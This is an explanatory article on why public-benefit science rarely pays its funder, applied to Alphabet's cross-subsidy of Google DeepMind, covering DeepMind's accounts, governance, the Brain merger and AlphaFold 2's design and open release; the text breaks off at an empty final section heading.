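# Google DeepMind's research and the case for companies paying for public-benefit science

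## Why science that anyone can use rarely pays the company that funds it

Google DeepMind is the main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory of Alphabet, the American holding company that owns Google. Google runs its search engine, YouTube and the Android phone system, and earns most of its money from advertising. Google's founders created Alphabet in 2015 to separate those businesses from newer ventures. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind as a London start-up in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, in 2023. Alphabet also owns Calico, which Google founded in 2013 to study the biology of ageing and look for treatments for age-related disease. In 2021 Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs under Hassabis to design drugs with AI, building on DeepMind's work on proteins.

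DeepMind first became widely known for programs that learned to play games. One of them, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold systems predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its medical work included Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with signs of kidney injury. It has also built weather-forecasting models and programs that prove mathematical theorems. It develops Gemini, the family of general-purpose AI models used in Google's chatbot and many other Google products.

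Gemini is a commercial product, but some of Google DeepMind's other work is public-benefit science, meaning research that mainly benefits people outside the company that pays for it. For example, a university biologist can look up a protein in the AlphaFold database for free. Alphabet can afford such work through cross-subsidy, which means using profits from one of its activities to pay for another. Economists have been explaining since the late 1950s why this kind of research would need a subsidy even when it is worth far more to the world than it costs.

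### Knowledge as a public good

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its supplier cannot easily withhold from people who have not paid. Street lighting is the usual textbook example, and a published scientific result comes close. The part of a discovery's value that goes to others who did not pay for it is called a spillover. Appropriability is how much of the value the funder can capture through patents, secrecy or sales. When appropriability is low, a company that judges projects by its own return will turn down research that would have been worth its cost to society.

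Richard Nelson, an economist then at the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to science in a 1959 article, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. Applied research has a fixed practical goal, so a firm can roughly estimate what success would earn. Basic research changes direction as results come in. Nelson gave the example of Louis Pasteur, who accidentally infected some chickens with a weak strain of cholera and later found that a fresh culture, which should have killed them, did them no harm. Pasteur dropped his original plan and investigated why. No firm could have forecast revenue from that, and the knowledge such work produces is often most useful as a starting point for someone else's research.

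Nelson made an exception for firms with many product lines, which have a better chance of finding a use for an unexpected result. On this view, the breadth of a firm's business matters more than its size. Chemists at the American company DuPont discovered that they could draw filaments out of a molten polymer, and they shifted their project to the filaments, which led to nylon. Nylon was used in textiles, cars and military hardware, and DuPont had operations in all three.

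Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate, gave the argument its general form. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, named three reasons why competitive markets would put too little money into research:

- Research is risky, and nobody will sell a company full insurance against failure, because a company with such insurance would have little reason to succeed.
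- Its product is information, which is hard to own. A buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. Using the information in a product also reveals part of it to rivals.
- Information costs a great deal to produce and almost nothing to pass on, so the best price from society's point of view is close to zero. At that price the producer earns nothing.

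Patents ease the second problem but worsen the third, because whatever a patent holder charges keeps some users away. Patents also can't cover every use of a discovery. Arrow imagined a metal that tests show is heat-resistant. A patent might cover uses of that metal, but another inventor who reads the result and then tests chemically related metals is also using the discovery, and no workable patent law would make him pay for that. This limit matters most for basic research, which is used only in further research. Such research is likely to have commercial value to the firm that did it only if the firm keeps others from using it, and that secrecy slows everyone's research.

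Even a perfect patent would leave a bias against the largest advances. Suppose an industry makes a product for $60 and sells 40 units at that price, and that customers buy one more unit for every dollar off. An inventor who cuts the cost to $50 can charge manufacturers a royalty of $10 per unit. The price stays at $60 and the inventor collects $400, the entire gain. If the inventor instead cuts the cost to $10, the most profitable royalty is $45. The price falls to $55, and buyers gain a little over $200 that the inventor cannot collect. Sales reach 45 units, but would have reached 90 if the price had fallen to $10. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show the pattern Arrow described, in which the inventor takes all the realised benefit of a modest improvement and only part of the benefit of a radical one.

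Two of Arrow's arguments are relevant to a company like Alphabet. He thought private enterprise could reduce the problem of risk only through large corporations that run many projects, each small relative to the company's net revenue, so that "the corporation acts as its own insurance company". He called this an imperfect solution, and it doesn't help a company capture the value of its research. He also showed that a monopolist gains less than a newcomer from improving its product, because the new profits partly replace profits it already had. This would reduce Google's incentive to improve search, but not its incentive to work on protein structures, where it had no earlier profits to lose.

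Nelson revisited both papers in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006). He stood by most of his argument but thought he had made two mistakes. He had assumed that nobody could patent natural phenomena, but American courts and patent offices had come to allow patents on isolated genes and purified proteins. He had also believed, like most people at the time, that basic research is done with little thought of practical use. By 2006 he thought most modern science belonged to fields with practical aims, and he described molecular biology as a hybrid that studies both the nature of life and the causes of disease. A company can keep the benefits of some basic research of this kind for itself, so it can choose how much to give away. Nelson thought patents on findings that other researchers need can slow a field down, because the holder decides who may work on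 the next step.

Companies have often funded research that made money for other companies. The founder of Microsoft Research, writing in Scientific American's *Basic Science Can't Survive without Government Funding*, listed several examples: Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, created the transistor, which earned billions for Intel; Xerox engineers invented the modern graphical interface, from which Apple and Microsoft profited most; and IBM pioneered a way to pack more data onto hard disks before losing the disk-drive business to Seagate and Western Digital. He and Bill Gates concluded that their laboratory should not do basic research because they could not have justified the budget to investors. He advocates government funding, and his list leaves out any laboratories that earned back their costs.

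Some firms still pay for basic research. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of a 1990 paper by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, describes such research as a very long-term investment, which suits entrenched firms that can plan far ahead. It adds that much of firms' basic research grew accidentally out of applied projects. Kealey argues in *The Case against Public Science* that research is not a public good at all, because copying it is slow and expensive.

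### How much of the value innovators keep

The best-known estimate of appropriability comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, a 2004 working paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. Schumpeterian profits are what an innovator earns above the normal return for investing and taking risks. When a new technology lowers costs, producers can pass the saving on to customers as lower prices or keep it as higher profits. Nordhaus built a model to estimate the split for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001.

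The result depends on two numbers, according to the summary of the paper in NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). Innovators capture about 7% of the gain from an innovation in its first year, and their extra profits then shrink by about 20% a year as patents expire, imitators catch up and better products arrive. Their share therefore falls to 5.6% after one year and about 2.3% after five, while society continues to benefit. Over the whole stream of benefits, innovators keep about 2.2%. Nordhaus conceded that this might look implausibly low for such an inventive economy. But he said it was consistent with the earnings of American non-financial companies, which large profits from innovation would have raised. Those companies had earned an average of only 5.9% after tax over the previous forty years, close to their cost of capital.

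The figure is an average inferred from a model of a whole economy, not from measurements of individual projects, and industries vary widely around it. Alphabet pays for research in two industries that NBER contrasts. In weather forecasting, the knowledge is public and producers keep very little of its value, while in pharmaceuticals, strong patents on well-defined products may let a firm keep a large fraction.

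Other methods give a less lopsided split. In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) used data on American companies from 1980 to 2015 to separate two effects of one firm's research and development (R&D) on another. Firms that patent in similar technologies benefit from each other's research, while firms that sell in the same markets lose customers to a rival's innovations. The benefit was much larger than the loss. They estimated the return on an additional dollar of R&D at 58% for society and 14% for the firm that spent it, so the firm's return was about a quarter of society's. This is a return on extra research spending, whereas Nordhaus divided up all the gains from productivity growth, regardless of whose research produced them, so both results can be right.

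Neither says how large the total is. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated it from the growth of the whole American economy, so that failed projects count among the costs and gains that one firm merely takes from another cancel out. Their formula for the ratio of benefit to cost is

ρ = (g / r) ÷ (x / y)

where g is the yearly growth in productivity that research brings about, r is the discount rate (the rate at which future gains lose value when converted into today's money), and x / y is the share of national income that goes into research. With g at 1.8%, x / y at 2.7% and a discount rate of 5%, a dollar of R&D yields about $13. The baseline credits formal R&D with all productivity growth, which is generous, and Jones and Summers go on to test corrections in both directions. ITIF's *Each Dollar of R&D Investment in the United States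 Returns $5* (2021), from a Washington technology-policy institute, drew its lower figure from an earlier version of the same study.

These totals show that Nordhaus's 2.2% is not the share companies expect to keep from the research they choose to fund. If a firm kept only 2.2% of the $13 return on each dollar it spent, it would get back 29 cents, and hardly any company would do research. Yet companies do a great deal of it. They presumably choose projects from which they expect to keep much more than the average share, and pass over those with large spillovers.

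### The break-even line

The 2.2% figure is still useful for seeing what low appropriability does to a single project. If a firm keeps 2.2% of a project's total value, it recovers its cost only when

0.022 × total value = cost

that is, when the total value is about 45 times the cost. A $100 million project would have to be worth about $4.5 billion to the world before the firm got its money back. The sum treats the 2.2% as everything the firm receives. Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return, so some of the research cost may already have come back by other routes, and 45 is best taken as a high bar. At the one-quarter share that Lucking and colleagues' figures suggest, the bar drops to about four times the cost.

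If a firm spends $100 million on research worth $1 billion to society as a whole, it gets back $22 million and loses $78 million. A start-up with no other income could not survive many such projects, and a manufacturer in a highly competitive market would give an advantage to any rival that didn't fund similar research. A company that makes $10 billion a year in profit from another business could easily absorb the loss, which is less than 1% of that profit.

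If the company's best alternative use of the $100 million would have returned $115 million, funding research that returned $22 million leaves it $93 million worse off. Shareholders or some commercial project must go without that money. The scientists and computers used for the research aren't available for products that customers would pay for. If the company publishes everything, it also gives up any larger share of the benefits it could have secured through patents or secrecy, and competitors learn what it has learned.

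### The case for paying anyway

The argument that a company should use other profits to fund public-benefit science has six premises and a conclusion.

1. Some research is worth many times its cost to society, even after allowing for the projects that fail.
2. When a company lets anyone use the results, it captures only a small part of that value, and many worthwhile projects therefore lose it money.
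3. Companies that need each project to pay for itself will leave those projects undone.
4. Governments, universities and charities will not do all of them either, or will do them later, because some need a combination of engineers, computing power and long-term funding that few institutions outside large companies have.
5. A company with large and durable profits from another business can bear the losses without endangering itself.
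6. What it gives up, in payments to shareholders and in commercial projects, is worth less to society than the research.
7. Such a company therefore does more good by funding some of this research, and releasing the results on terms that let outsiders use them, than by keeping to projects that pay.

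## How Alphabet pays for DeepMind and who controls it

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for £400 million, and Google and its parent, Alphabet, have covered nearly all of the laboratory's costs since. Venture capital funded DeepMind before the sale. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site that draws on a biography of Hassabis, reports that the investor Peter Thiel bought nearly half of the company for $2.3 million, and that DeepMind raised another $25 million in 2013. Hassabis was tired of proving the company's worth to successive investors. Google offered computing power and let DeepMind run its own affairs.

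### Losses, a waived loan and a first profit

DeepMind remained a British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, and British companies of its size must publish accounts every year. Its first revenue, about £40 million, came in 2016, according to City A.M.'s *Google’s DeepMind tripled its multimillion pound spending on artificial intelligence tech talent*. Business Insider linked revenue growth in 2017 to work that helped Google, such as cooling its data centres. Costs grew much faster than revenue, and DeepMind lost about £1.34 billion in the four years to the end of 2019.

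| Year | Turnover (£ million) | Profit or loss for the year (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | −94 |
| 2017 | 54 | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 174 |

The table stops at 2024; the accounts for 2025 were due on 30 September 2026. The figures for 2017 and 2018 come from Lanxon's (2019) report for Bloomberg.

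Alphabet covered the early losses by lending DeepMind money. DeepMind's 2018 accounts showed debts of £1.04 billion, including £883 million owed to Alphabet, according to City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. The following year Google's Irish subsidiary waived £1.1 billion in loans and interest, as Thomson (2020) reported in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*. The waiver is the clearest example of cross-subsidy in DeepMind's accounts. The balance sheet for 2024 still includes a "capital contribution" of £1,114.8 million, which is almost certainly the same money.

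In 2020 DeepMind made its first profit, of £43.8 million. Its turnover more than tripled that year, but DeepMind gave no specific reason for the increase. Hellard pointed out in *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* that DeepMind sold nothing directly to consumers and had announced no deals with customers outside Alphabet.

### How to read DeepMind's accounts

Turnover usually means sales to customers. DeepMind's is intra-group turnover, which means revenue that a subsidiary receives from its own parent group. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describes the £1,325 million as payment from other Alphabet companies for research and development. DeepMind does the research under contract, adds a margin to its costs and charges the total to the group:

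turnover = costs × (1 + margin)

In 2024 DeepMind's administration expenses, which include nearly all its costs, were £1,114 million. Turnover exceeded these expenses by 19%, up from 10% in 2023 and 7% in 2022. Most of the reported profit is this difference, less tax, which is how profit could rise by 54% in 2024 while turnover fell by 13%. The profit did not necessarily depend on whether that year's research succeeded.

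Tax law requires companies in the same group to charge each other roughly what independent firms would, so a source who told CNBC that the payments behind DeepMind's 2020 results could be "entirely arbitrary" went too far. For 2024 the auditors, Ernst & Young, reviewed DeepMind's pricing policy and tested the charges. But a price that satisfies a tax authority doesn't show what the research is worth, so neither the losses before 2020 nor the later profits measure its value. Google was already using DeepMind's work to save energy in data centres and improve travel times in Google Maps during the loss-making years. If it had paid more for that work, DeepMind would have reported smaller losses on the same research. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) interpreted the first profit as a sign of dependence on Google's products and business model,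 which is a safer reading than commercial success.

Turnover is also a poor guide to how much research DeepMind does. Between 2023 and 2024, staff and related costs rose by 22%, from £826 million to £1,012 million, while all other administration expenses fell from about £564 million to about £102 million. The directors attribute the overall fall in administration expenses to smaller "recharges", which are bills from other Alphabet companies for things they provide to DeepMind. Some costs, perhaps for computing, may therefore have moved to another company's books while the research continued.

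DeepMind Technologies Limited is now more of an accounting unit than a self-contained laboratory. By 2022, other Alphabet companies directly employed its workforce, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), and they charge it for the staff. At the end of 2024, its equipment and furniture had a book value of £176,000, and its computers had a book value of zero. Neither Hassabis nor the other founders were among its two directors that year. With each set of accounts, Google renews its promise to support the company financially for at least twelve months.

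DeepMind paid its parent a dividend of £175 million in 2023, more than DeepMind's profit for the year, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024). At the end of 2024, after five profitable years, DeepMind still had accumulated losses of £559 million.

### Why donations don't measure public-benefit science

The accounts list one item that looks like spending for the benefit of outsiders: "academic donations and sponsorships". These came to £14.4 million in 2023 and £3.9 million in 2024. As a share of turnover:

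- 2023: 14.4 ÷ 1,527 = 0.94%
- 2024: 3.9 ÷ 1,325 = 0.29%

The share was 0.40% in 2021 and 0.92% in 2022, so 2024 was the lowest of the four years. This decline applies only to gifts made by this one company, and DeepMind's total spending on the public is at least 1% of its income.

Donations pay for work at other institutions. When DeepMind's own scientists develop a system and publish it, the cost goes under staff and computing, along with the cost of commercial work. A laboratory that released every result but gave nothing to universities would therefore score zero on this measure, well below a secretive one that sponsored many professorships, even if it sponsored them mainly to recruit students. The denominator is also unreliable, because it depends on internal prices and on which Alphabet company pays which bill. Another part of the group could have taken over some of the donations in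 2024.

A better measure would be what Alphabet spends on public-benefit science, including computing, but neither DeepMind's accounts nor Alphabet's published segment figures show this separately.

### Where DeepMind appears in Alphabet's results

Alphabet reports its results in segments, so that investors can see which businesses make money. Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* gives these figures for 2025:

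| Part of Alphabet | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Services (search, YouTube, advertising, Android and other products) | 342.7 | 139.4 |
| Google Cloud | 58.7 | 13.9 |
| Other Bets | 1.5 | −7.5 |
| Alphabet-level activities | none | −16.8 |
| Total, including a small loss on currency hedging in revenue | 402.8 | 129.0 |

Google's two segments earned $153.3 billion. Other Bets and Alphabet-level activities used $24.3 billion, or about 16% of that. After investment income and tax, Alphabet's profit was $132.2 billion, according to edgar.tools' *Alphabet Inc*, a digest of the company's filings.

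Until the end of 2022, Alphabet counted DeepMind in Other Bets, its segment for ventures outside Google. It then moved DeepMind to the central category now called Alphabet-level activities. That category mainly covers shared AI research, including the development of general AI models, according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*. The category's losses grew from $9.2 billion in 2023 to $16.8 billion in 2025. The figures don't separate the costs of protein models from those of chatbots, though most outsiders would guess that Gemini accounts for much of the increase.

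The Other Bets figure is no more precise, because it combines Calico with the driverless-taxi company Waymo, the health company Verily, an internet provider, a drone-delivery business and two investment funds, among others. The segment's loss grew by about $3 billion in 2025, but nobody can work out Calico's costs from that.

Alphabet can afford DeepMind's work. DeepMind's turnover in 2024 was about $1.7 billion at that year's exchange rate, or 1.5% of Alphabet's operating profit of $112.4 billion. Alphabet spent about $49 billion on research and development that year, nearly thirty times as much. The $1.7 billion excludes any computing or staff that other Alphabet companies paid for without charging DeepMind, so the laboratory's full cost was probably higher. But even several times that amount would have been a small part of the group's profit, and only some of the money went on public-benefit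 science.

### The attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders did not want Google alone to decide how their technology would be used. When they sold the company, Google promised them an outside board to oversee safety and ethics, but the board never became a working check on Google. Its members met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, who had been an early investor in DeepMind. Later that year Musk helped to found a rival laboratory, OpenAI.

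The founders then looked for a new legal structure. Talks with Google produced a term sheet, an outline of a possible deal, in 2016. In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told staff they planned to separate and become a "global interest company", a phrase with no legal meaning that was supposed to convey that DeepMind's technology would affect the whole world. The Wall Street Journal described this plan in May 2021. In the negotiations DeepMind sought to become a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that charities often use. Alphabet would keep funding DeepMind and receive an exclusive licence to its technology, but could not use it for weapons or surveillance.

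Hassabis and Suleyman also persuaded Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards separating DeepMind from Google, according to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), citing the book, reports that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go. Google ended the talks in April 2021 and kept full ownership.

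DeepMind's revenue and losses imply costs of about £357 million in 2017 and £742 million in 2019. At the exchange rates of the time, Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered about two years of costs at the 2017 level, or one year at the 2019 level. An independent DeepMind would have had to keep depending on Alphabet, the company it wanted to leave, or find new investors and paying customers. Investors and customers would have pushed it towards work that earns money, which is the pressure that cross-subsidy is supposed to remove.

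Axios argued in March 2026 that the failure had become an advantage, because DeepMind was the only major AI laboratory that didn't have to prepare for a stock-market flotation while competing to build better models. Hassabis, it said, was the only leader of such a laboratory who didn't have to worry about the bill, "for now". A rich parent frees a laboratory from fund-raising, but it also decides what the laboratory works on and what it may publish. The rejected structure might have limited that power. The proposed restrictions that became public concerned weapons and surveillance, and would not have guaranteed a budget for biology or free access to results.

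### Who can decide to fund work that loses money

At most large listed companies, dissatisfied shareholders can vote out the directors. Alphabet's founders can prevent that, because Alphabet has three classes of share:

- Class A shares carry one vote each.
- Class B shares carry ten votes each, and do not trade on the stock market. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of them.
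- Class C shares carry no votes, except where the law requires it.

In 2026, Alphabet's roughly 836 million Class B shares made up 7% of its shares but carried 59% of the votes (8.36 billion of 14.18 billion). Page and Brin together controlled 52.7% of the votes, enough to decide the election of directors. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that both also sit on the board. All ten shareholder proposals at the June 2026 annual meeting failed.

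Other shareholders can't use their votes to stop a money-losing research programme that Page and Brin support. They could sue the directors for neglecting the company's interests, but American courts rarely overrule a business decision made in good faith, and a company can usually point to some benefit from research, such as a better reputation or easier recruitment of scientists. This protection from shareholders is unusual and suits projects that need a decade or more.

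But this arrangement depends on Page and Brin, who could use the same votes to back managers who want to end the research. Nobody else could outvote them, and nothing in Alphabet's ownership structure obliges them to fund public-benefit science. Their control would shrink if they sold enough shares, because a Class B share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, according to a 2026 Alphabet prospectus.

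The founders' votes can't stop other investors from selling. In October 2026 Alphabet lost $482 billion of its market value in one day, the largest such fall in its history. International Business Times UK's *Google Parent Alphabet Bleeds $482B in Single Day* (2026) attributed the fall to disappointing growth in search and the rising cost of AI infrastructure. A lower share price makes it more expensive for Alphabet to pay staff in shares or to raise money by issuing new ones, as the 2026 prospectus was meant to do.

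Investors were objecting to data centres, which cost far more than protein research. Early in 2026, Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital investment that year, about twice the $91.4 billion it spent in 2025, according to *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026), an essay on a personal blog. Competition with Gemini for computers and engineers is a more likely threat to public-benefit science than investor objections. The founders can ignore a shareholder vote, but they may still decide to prioritise a commercial model when assigning those computers and engineers.

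### The merger with Google Brain

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google Brain was based mainly in California and closer to Google's products. Hassabis became head of the new organisation, Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* describes the earlier DeepMind as a semi-autonomous laboratory that published papers and had never released a consumer product. After the merger, Google DeepMind was responsible for Gemini, on which much of Google's business came to depend.

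DeepMind's British accounts show little of this. The directors wrote that the merger had no impact on the company's operations in 2023, which is plausible because its staff and computers already belonged to other parts of the group. But the company's stated mission changed. In the 2022 accounts it was to "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". In the 2023 accounts it was to build AI responsibly, benefit humanity and "improve billions of people's lives", with no mention of science. The company's stated speciality also changed, from machine-learning research and its applications to "AI systems development". The new wording fits the new responsibilities, though wording in a company report is weak evidence of what researchers do.

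The merger also ended much of the practical independence that DeepMind had kept after the 2021 talks failed. Before 2023, Google could treat DeepMind's science as a side investment and rely on Google Brain for research closer to its products. Afterwards, the same managers had to divide people and computing between scientific projects and a product that competed directly with OpenAI's. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, in a reorganisation that he and Pichai announced to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). According to Huxiu, Google DeepMind no longer has a chief executive of its own.

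## AlphaFold 2 and the free protein database

AlphaFold 2 is the best-known public-benefit science that Alphabet has paid for. DeepMind did much of the work that led to it in 2018 and 2019, when the laboratory lost nearly £950 million and Alphabet covered the losses. DeepMind then gave away the program and the predicted shapes of more than 200 million proteins.

### The protein-structure problem

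A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Almost all living things use the same 20 kinds, and an organism's DNA sets their order along the chain. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Knowing the structure can help chemists design drugs. For example, HIV needs an enzyme called HIV-1 protease to copy itself. Structural biologists first reported the enzyme's shape in 1989, and chemists designed molecules to fit into it and block it. American regulators approved the first of these drugs, saquinavir, in 1995.

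Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply from DNA, but finding its shape takes far more work. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work out its shape from the pattern of scattered rays. A single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Public databases contain hundreds of millions of protein sequences, but fewer than 0.1% of those proteins have an experimental structure.

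The alternative is to calculate the shape from the sequence. A computer can't try every possible shape. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ of them. At 10¹³ shapes per second, checking them all would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. AlphaFold 2 instead predicts the final shape from patterns in known proteins, without simulating the physical process of folding.

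### How AlphaFold 2 works

The user enters one amino-acid sequence into AlphaFold 2. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains that the program first searches public databases for related sequences from other organisms. It lines them up in a table, called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row per protein and one column per position.

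The alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. Suppose positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 12 may stop the protein working unless position 80 changes too. The two positions will therefore tend to change together across many species. The program also looks up known structures of similar proteins, but it performs nearly as well without them.

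The first part of the neural network, called the Evoformer, works on the alignment and on a second table, the pair table. For every pair of positions in the protein, this table stores what the network has inferred about how the two relate in space. The Evoformer has 48 blocks, and each one uses the alignment to update the pair table, and the pair table to set how much weight each part of the alignment gets.

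The entries in the pair table have to fit together, because some sets of distances can't exist in three dimensions. For any three positions A, B and C:

distance(A, C) ≤ distance(A, B) + distance(B, C)

If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 ångströms apart. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) The Evoformer therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to.

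The second part, the structure module, turns these tables into positions for the atoms. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them. The pieces don't have to join up during this stage, so the network can correct one region without rearranging the rest of the chain. The module also predicts the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone. Afterwards, a conventional physics program repairs any impossible bonds.

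The network then feeds its results back into itself and repeats the process, which the developers call recycling. Jumper and colleagues recorded 192 intermediate structures, one after each block in four passes through the 48 blocks. For one protein, the network found the final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the structure several times and needed nearly all the blocks.

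AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score estimates how well the predicted distances around that amino acid would match those in an experimental structure. In a test on 10,795 protein chains, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was 0.76. Biologists can use the scores to decide which parts of a prediction to rely on.

DeepMind first trained a model on experimental structures and used it to predict the shapes of about 356,000 other proteins. Three-quarters of the final model's training examples came from those predictions and one-quarter from experiments. A training run used 128 cores of Google's specialised AI chips for about eleven days. Many universities could have afforded that much computing. The team was probably harder to match. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, nearly all of them at DeepMind, and they had time to try designs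 that failed.

### The blind test in 2020

Since 1994, researchers who predict protein structures have compared their methods in a contest held every two years called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction). The organisers collect structures that experimenters have solved but not yet made public. They give competitors the proteins' sequences and compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

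CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures the share of amino acids a team placed close enough to their true positions. The organisers had long treated 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy. Until 2016, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. DeepMind's first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018. AlphaFold 2, an entirely new design, averaged nearly 90 at CASP14 in 2020.

Jumper and colleagues also reported the error as a distance. They superimposed each predicted structure on the real one, left out the worst-fitting 5% of amino acids and calculated

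error = √(sum of squared distances ÷ number of atoms compared)

These are the median errors on CASP14's 87 protein domains, which are sections of protein that fold as units:

| | AlphaFold 2 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| All atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |

In a protein structure prediction contest with 146 entries, AlphaFold 2's typical backbone error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom. DeepMind wrote the paper reporting this result, but outsiders chose the proteins and kept the answers hidden, so the result is more convincing than a score on a company's own test. The accuracy held up on a larger sample of 3,144 newer protein chains without a close match in the training data, where the median backbone error was 1.46 Å.

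### What governments had already paid for

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive where structural biologists have deposited their results since the early 1970s. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit a structure there before they can publish a paper about it. The archive now has about 250,000 entries, covering around 130,000 unique protein structures. Governments and charities paid for most of the experiments behind these entries, and governments built most of the large X-ray facilities that crystallographers use.

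Hill and Stein's figure of $100,000 per structure gives a rough idea of what it would cost to replace the archive:

- Unique structures only: 130,000 × $100,000 = $13 billion
- Every entry: 250,000 × $100,000 = $25 billion

The higher figure is probably too high, because some entries are near-copies that took little extra work and because DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 only on structures released by April 2018. But even the lower figure is more than ten times what it cost to run all of DeepMind in 2019.

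The sequence databases were also public. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large collections of sequences, mostly from microbes in the environment, AlphaFold 2's average CASP14 score fell by 6.1 points. AlphaFold 2's developers had helped build one of the two, a collection of 2.2 billion sequences, and had released it for anyone to use. Several rival teams used it in the contest.

In *Starting at Go*, an essay for a medical prize that AlphaFold's creators won, Rothman (2023) credits decades of experimental work and earlier statistical methods as well as DeepMind's neural networks. DeepMind therefore benefited from large spillovers before it created any. But every other team at CASP14 could use the same publicly funded archive, and the best of them had a backbone error almost three times as large as that of AlphaFold 2, which Alphabet funded.

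### How DeepMind released it

DeepMind announced its CASP14 result in November 2020 and published the paper and the code in July 2021. That month it also launched the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database with EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute, which is part of a research organisation funded mainly by European governments. The database grew in three steps:

- July 2021: about 365,000 structures, including almost every human protein
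- December 2021: another 560,000, covering most of a curated list of important proteins
- July 2022: more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein sequence then known

Before the database's first release, experimental structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*). DeepMind left out viral proteins for safety reasons and very long proteins because predicting them took too much computing.

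DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code, database and model weights on different terms. The code was licensed for commercial use from the start, and anyone, including drug companies, could use the database if they credited the source. The weights were initially for non-commercial use only, so a drug company could look up a known protein but couldn't use DeepMind's weights to predict the shape of one it had designed itself. DeepMind lifted that limit in early 2022. With AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor that also covers other molecules, it restricted the weights again, this time to academic research.

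DeepMind and EMBL-EBI renewed their partnership on 7 October 2025. According to EMBL, EMBL-EBI's parent organisation, they updated the database to match current sequence records and added isoforms (variants of a protein made from the same gene). Users can now download the alignment used for each prediction. In March 2026 the partners added 1.7 million predicted complexes of joined proteins, according to Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database*. Seoul National University and the chip maker NVIDIA helped produce them.

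Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold free caused friction inside Google, according to *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (Scientific American, August 2026). AlphaFold had brought Google prestige but little direct revenue. The evidence is weak, since the article doesn't name anyone who objected or say when the dispute took place. The account is plausible, though, because drug companies would probably have paid for exclusive or early access, and open release gave up that income. Any objections didn't stop DeepMind from allowing commercial use in 2022 or renewing the partnership in 2025.

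Alphabet did keep some of the value. Its scientists understood the system better than anyone outside, and Isomorphic Labs could use that knowledge to design drugs. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which presumably helped with recruitment. EMBL-EBI also chose Google Cloud for a five-year partnership (Digitalisation World, *EMBL-EBI selects Google Cloud*), though AlphaFold may not have influenced that choice.

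### The Innovation Growth Lab study

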